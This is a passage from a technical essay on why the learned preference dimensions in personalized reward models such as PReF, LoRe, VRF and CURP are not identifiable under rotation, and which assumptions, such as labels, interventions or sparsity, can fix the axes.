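PReF's penalty on squared weights limits how large the weights get, but it can't determine which rotation to use because rotating the weights doesn't change the penalty. In the example, the penalty is 1.25 both before and after the rotation.

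The choice of axes doesn't affect predictions of preferences, and PReF's rule for choosing questions gives the same answer after a rotation. But the choice matters to someone who wants to interpret or adjust a single preference. In the rotated model, the first feature is $0.6 \times \text{brevity} - 0.8 \times \text{formality}$. An engineer who believes that it measures brevity and raises the user's weight on it by 1 will raise the weight on brevity by only 0.6 and lower the weight on formality by 0.8, so the responses will become more casual as well as shorter.

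LoRe requires weights to be non-negative and sum to 1, which rules out most rotations but leaves some freedom in choosing the reward functions. Suppose every user's weights lie between $(0.7, 0.3)$ and $(0.3, 0.7)$. We can replace the two reward functions with the mixtures $0.7\phi_1 + 0.3\phi_2$ and $0.3\phi_1 + 0.7\phi_2$. A user with weights $(0.7, 0.3)$ then has weights $(1, 0)$, a user with $(0.6, 0.4)$ has $(0.75, 0.25)$, and every score stays the same. The ambiguity disappears if we can assume that, for each dimension, at least one user cares only about that dimension.

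The most diverse PersonalLLM users come close to meeting that condition, and the ten reward models used to simulate them are known. Bose and colleagues could easily have compared LoRe's learned functions with those ten, but they report only how well the model predicts preferences.

### The impossibility result of Locatello and colleagues

The problem also arises outside preference models. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) studied models that try to recover hidden factors, such as an object's shape and color, from unlabelled images. It proved that this is impossible without further assumptions about the model or the data, even when the true factors are statistically independent.

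The argument also uses a rotation. Suppose two independent factors each follow a standard normal distribution. Their joint distribution is a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation. The rotated coordinates are also independent and normal, but each mixes both factors. A model that starts from these coordinates and undoes the rotation internally generates the same images as one that starts from the original factors. For other continuous distributions, the proof transforms each factor to be normal, rotates, and then reverses the transformation.

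Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets. The random seed and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to pick out the well-separated models without labels. (Shai and colleagues' transformers did learn factored representations without labels, but from sequences, whose order over time provides structure that the theorem doesn't assume.)

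Inner-product models have an advantage here because they combine the factors linearly. If users' weights on the true dimensions are independent and not normally distributed, independent component analysis can recover the axes, apart from their order, sign and scale. But tastes may well be correlated. If people who like short answers also tend to like casual ones, the method would return axes that mix the two.

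### What can fix the axes

*Labels* are the most direct solution. If people rate some responses for brevity, a regression on the rotated features recovers brevity as $0.6\phi_1 + 0.8\phi_2$. For the first response, this gives $0.24 + 1.76 = 2$, the original value.

However, labelling one axis doesn't settle how much the user cares about it. A weight describes the effect of one feature with the others held fixed, so its meaning depends on what the others are. If brevity remains the first feature but the sum of formality and brevity replaces formality as the second, the response's features become $(2, 3)$, and the weights that preserve every score are $(0.5, 0.5)$. The user's weight on brevity has fallen from 1 to 0.5, although neither her preferences nor the brevity axis has changed.

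*Interventions* avoid this difficulty. Suppose an editor shortens a response and changes nothing else, which adds $(1, 0)$ to the original features. In the rotated model, the same edit adds $(0.6, 0.8)$, and the user's score rises by $0.2(0.6) + 1.1(0.8) = 1$, just as it does in the original model. The edit has the same effect on the score whatever axes the model uses. In practice, it is hard to make an edit that changes only one thing, because shortening a response usually also removes some content.

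*Sparsity* is the assumption that each user cares about only a few dimensions. Two users with weights $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ have absolute weights that sum to 2. After the rotation, their weights are $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(-0.8, 0.6)$, which sum to 2.8 in absolute value, so a penalty on absolute weights favors the original axes. For the user with $(1, 0.5)$, though, the total falls from 1.5 to 1.3, so the same penalty favors the rotated ones. Sparsity therefore helps only if enough users have narrow preferences. PReF's simulated users, who each had two traits, would suit this assumption well, but PReF penalizes squared weights, which doesn't make use of sparsity.

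*Known changes between environments* can also identify an axis. Suppose we know that people want shorter answers on a phone than on a computer and that their other preferences stay the same. The difference between a user's weights in the two settings then points along brevity, whatever axes the model has learned. This conclusion depends on nothing else changing, but people may also ask different kinds of question on a phone.

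### Tests of single dimensions

Shenfeld and colleagues interpreted their features after training by calculating the features' principal components over many responses, giving GPT-4 the responses at the two extremes of each component and asking what distinguished them. Some of the answers, such as "Informal vs. Formal", closely matched traits used to create the simulated users, which is evidence that the learned space contains those traits. But a principal component will mix two traits that vary together, and a label based on the extremes can miss one of them. The researchers knew the simulated users' traits, so they could have raised one weight at a time and measured whether the other traits of the chosen responses changed, but they don't report doing this.

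VRF uses 8 or 12 dimensions, depending on the dataset. It places users and preference types in a shared space, represents each as a probability distribution, and gives each user more weight on the types closest to them. A penalty keeps the types apart in this space, and removing it lowered accuracy on the most diverse PersonalLLM users from 95.3% to 91.7%. However, the penalty doesn't require the types' reward functions to measure different qualities.

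To name the types, Lee and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 describe ten choices by the users closest to each one. The labels include "Thorough & Genuine" and "Empathetic & Principled", which are hardly distinct. They also describe groups of users, who may share several tastes, rather than what each function rewards. In another experiment in the same paper, GPT-5 mini wrote eight answers to each prompt, one in the style of each label, and the researchers used the complete personalized score to choose among them. They could have used these answers to test the labels more strictly, by checking whether each function gave its highest score to the answer in its own style.

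Success at blending styles isn't evidence that individual dimensions have clear meanings either. *Syntax-Guided Diffusion Language Models with User-Integrated Personalization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds each style as a weighted combination of shared building blocks and creates unseen styles by interpolating between learned weights. The point halfway between two weight vectors represents the same blend after any invertible change of axes, so interpolation can work even if no block has a clear meaning.

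*CURP* (Wang, Mou and colleagues, 2026) replaces continuous weights with a codebook, a fixed list of vectors shared by all users. It embeds each item in a user's history, cuts the embedding into four equal parts and replaces each part with the nearest of 1,000 vectors stored for that part. These 4,000 vectors can form $1{,}000^4$, or a trillion, combinations. CURP then computes two summaries of the history, one that depends on the current request and one meant to capture stable traits. It feeds both to a frozen language model as extra input.

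CURP did best on four of the six tasks in LaMP, a personalization benchmark. It tagged films correctly 62.9% of the time, compared with 56.5% for a method that compresses the user's history into a single vector. It scored 51.8% on identifying citations, barely above the unpersonalized model's 51.4%. These scores measure the whole system and don't show what any stored vector means.

Wang and colleagues describe the vectors as capturing distinct aspects of a user, with illustrative labels such as "Teenager" and "Sport Fan", but the way they build the codebook doesn't ensure that the vectors do so. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction, variety and even use of the vectors, and the four parts are blocks of coordinates. Rotating the embeddings before cutting them would preserve every distance between items but produce different parts. CURP computes the stable summary without the current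 request, so the summary can't change with that request, though it could still contain the topics that the user usually writes about.

Giving a model a separate input for the user is an even weaker form of factoring. The ranking model in *Rethinking Personalized Generation: Test-Time Alignment via Factorized Ranking Models* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) has such an input but learns no personal weights. "Factorized" here refers to separating understanding the text from scoring it. The ranker takes three activations from the language model that wrote the response (one each for the request, the user's profile and the response), joins them and passes them through a small network that outputs a score. With 1 to 30 million parameters, it chose better responses than general reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on all nine datasets tested. But its network can combine the three activations in any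 way, so it has no preference dimensions to interpret. The language model also reads the profile before it writes, so the activation for the response may already contain information about the user.
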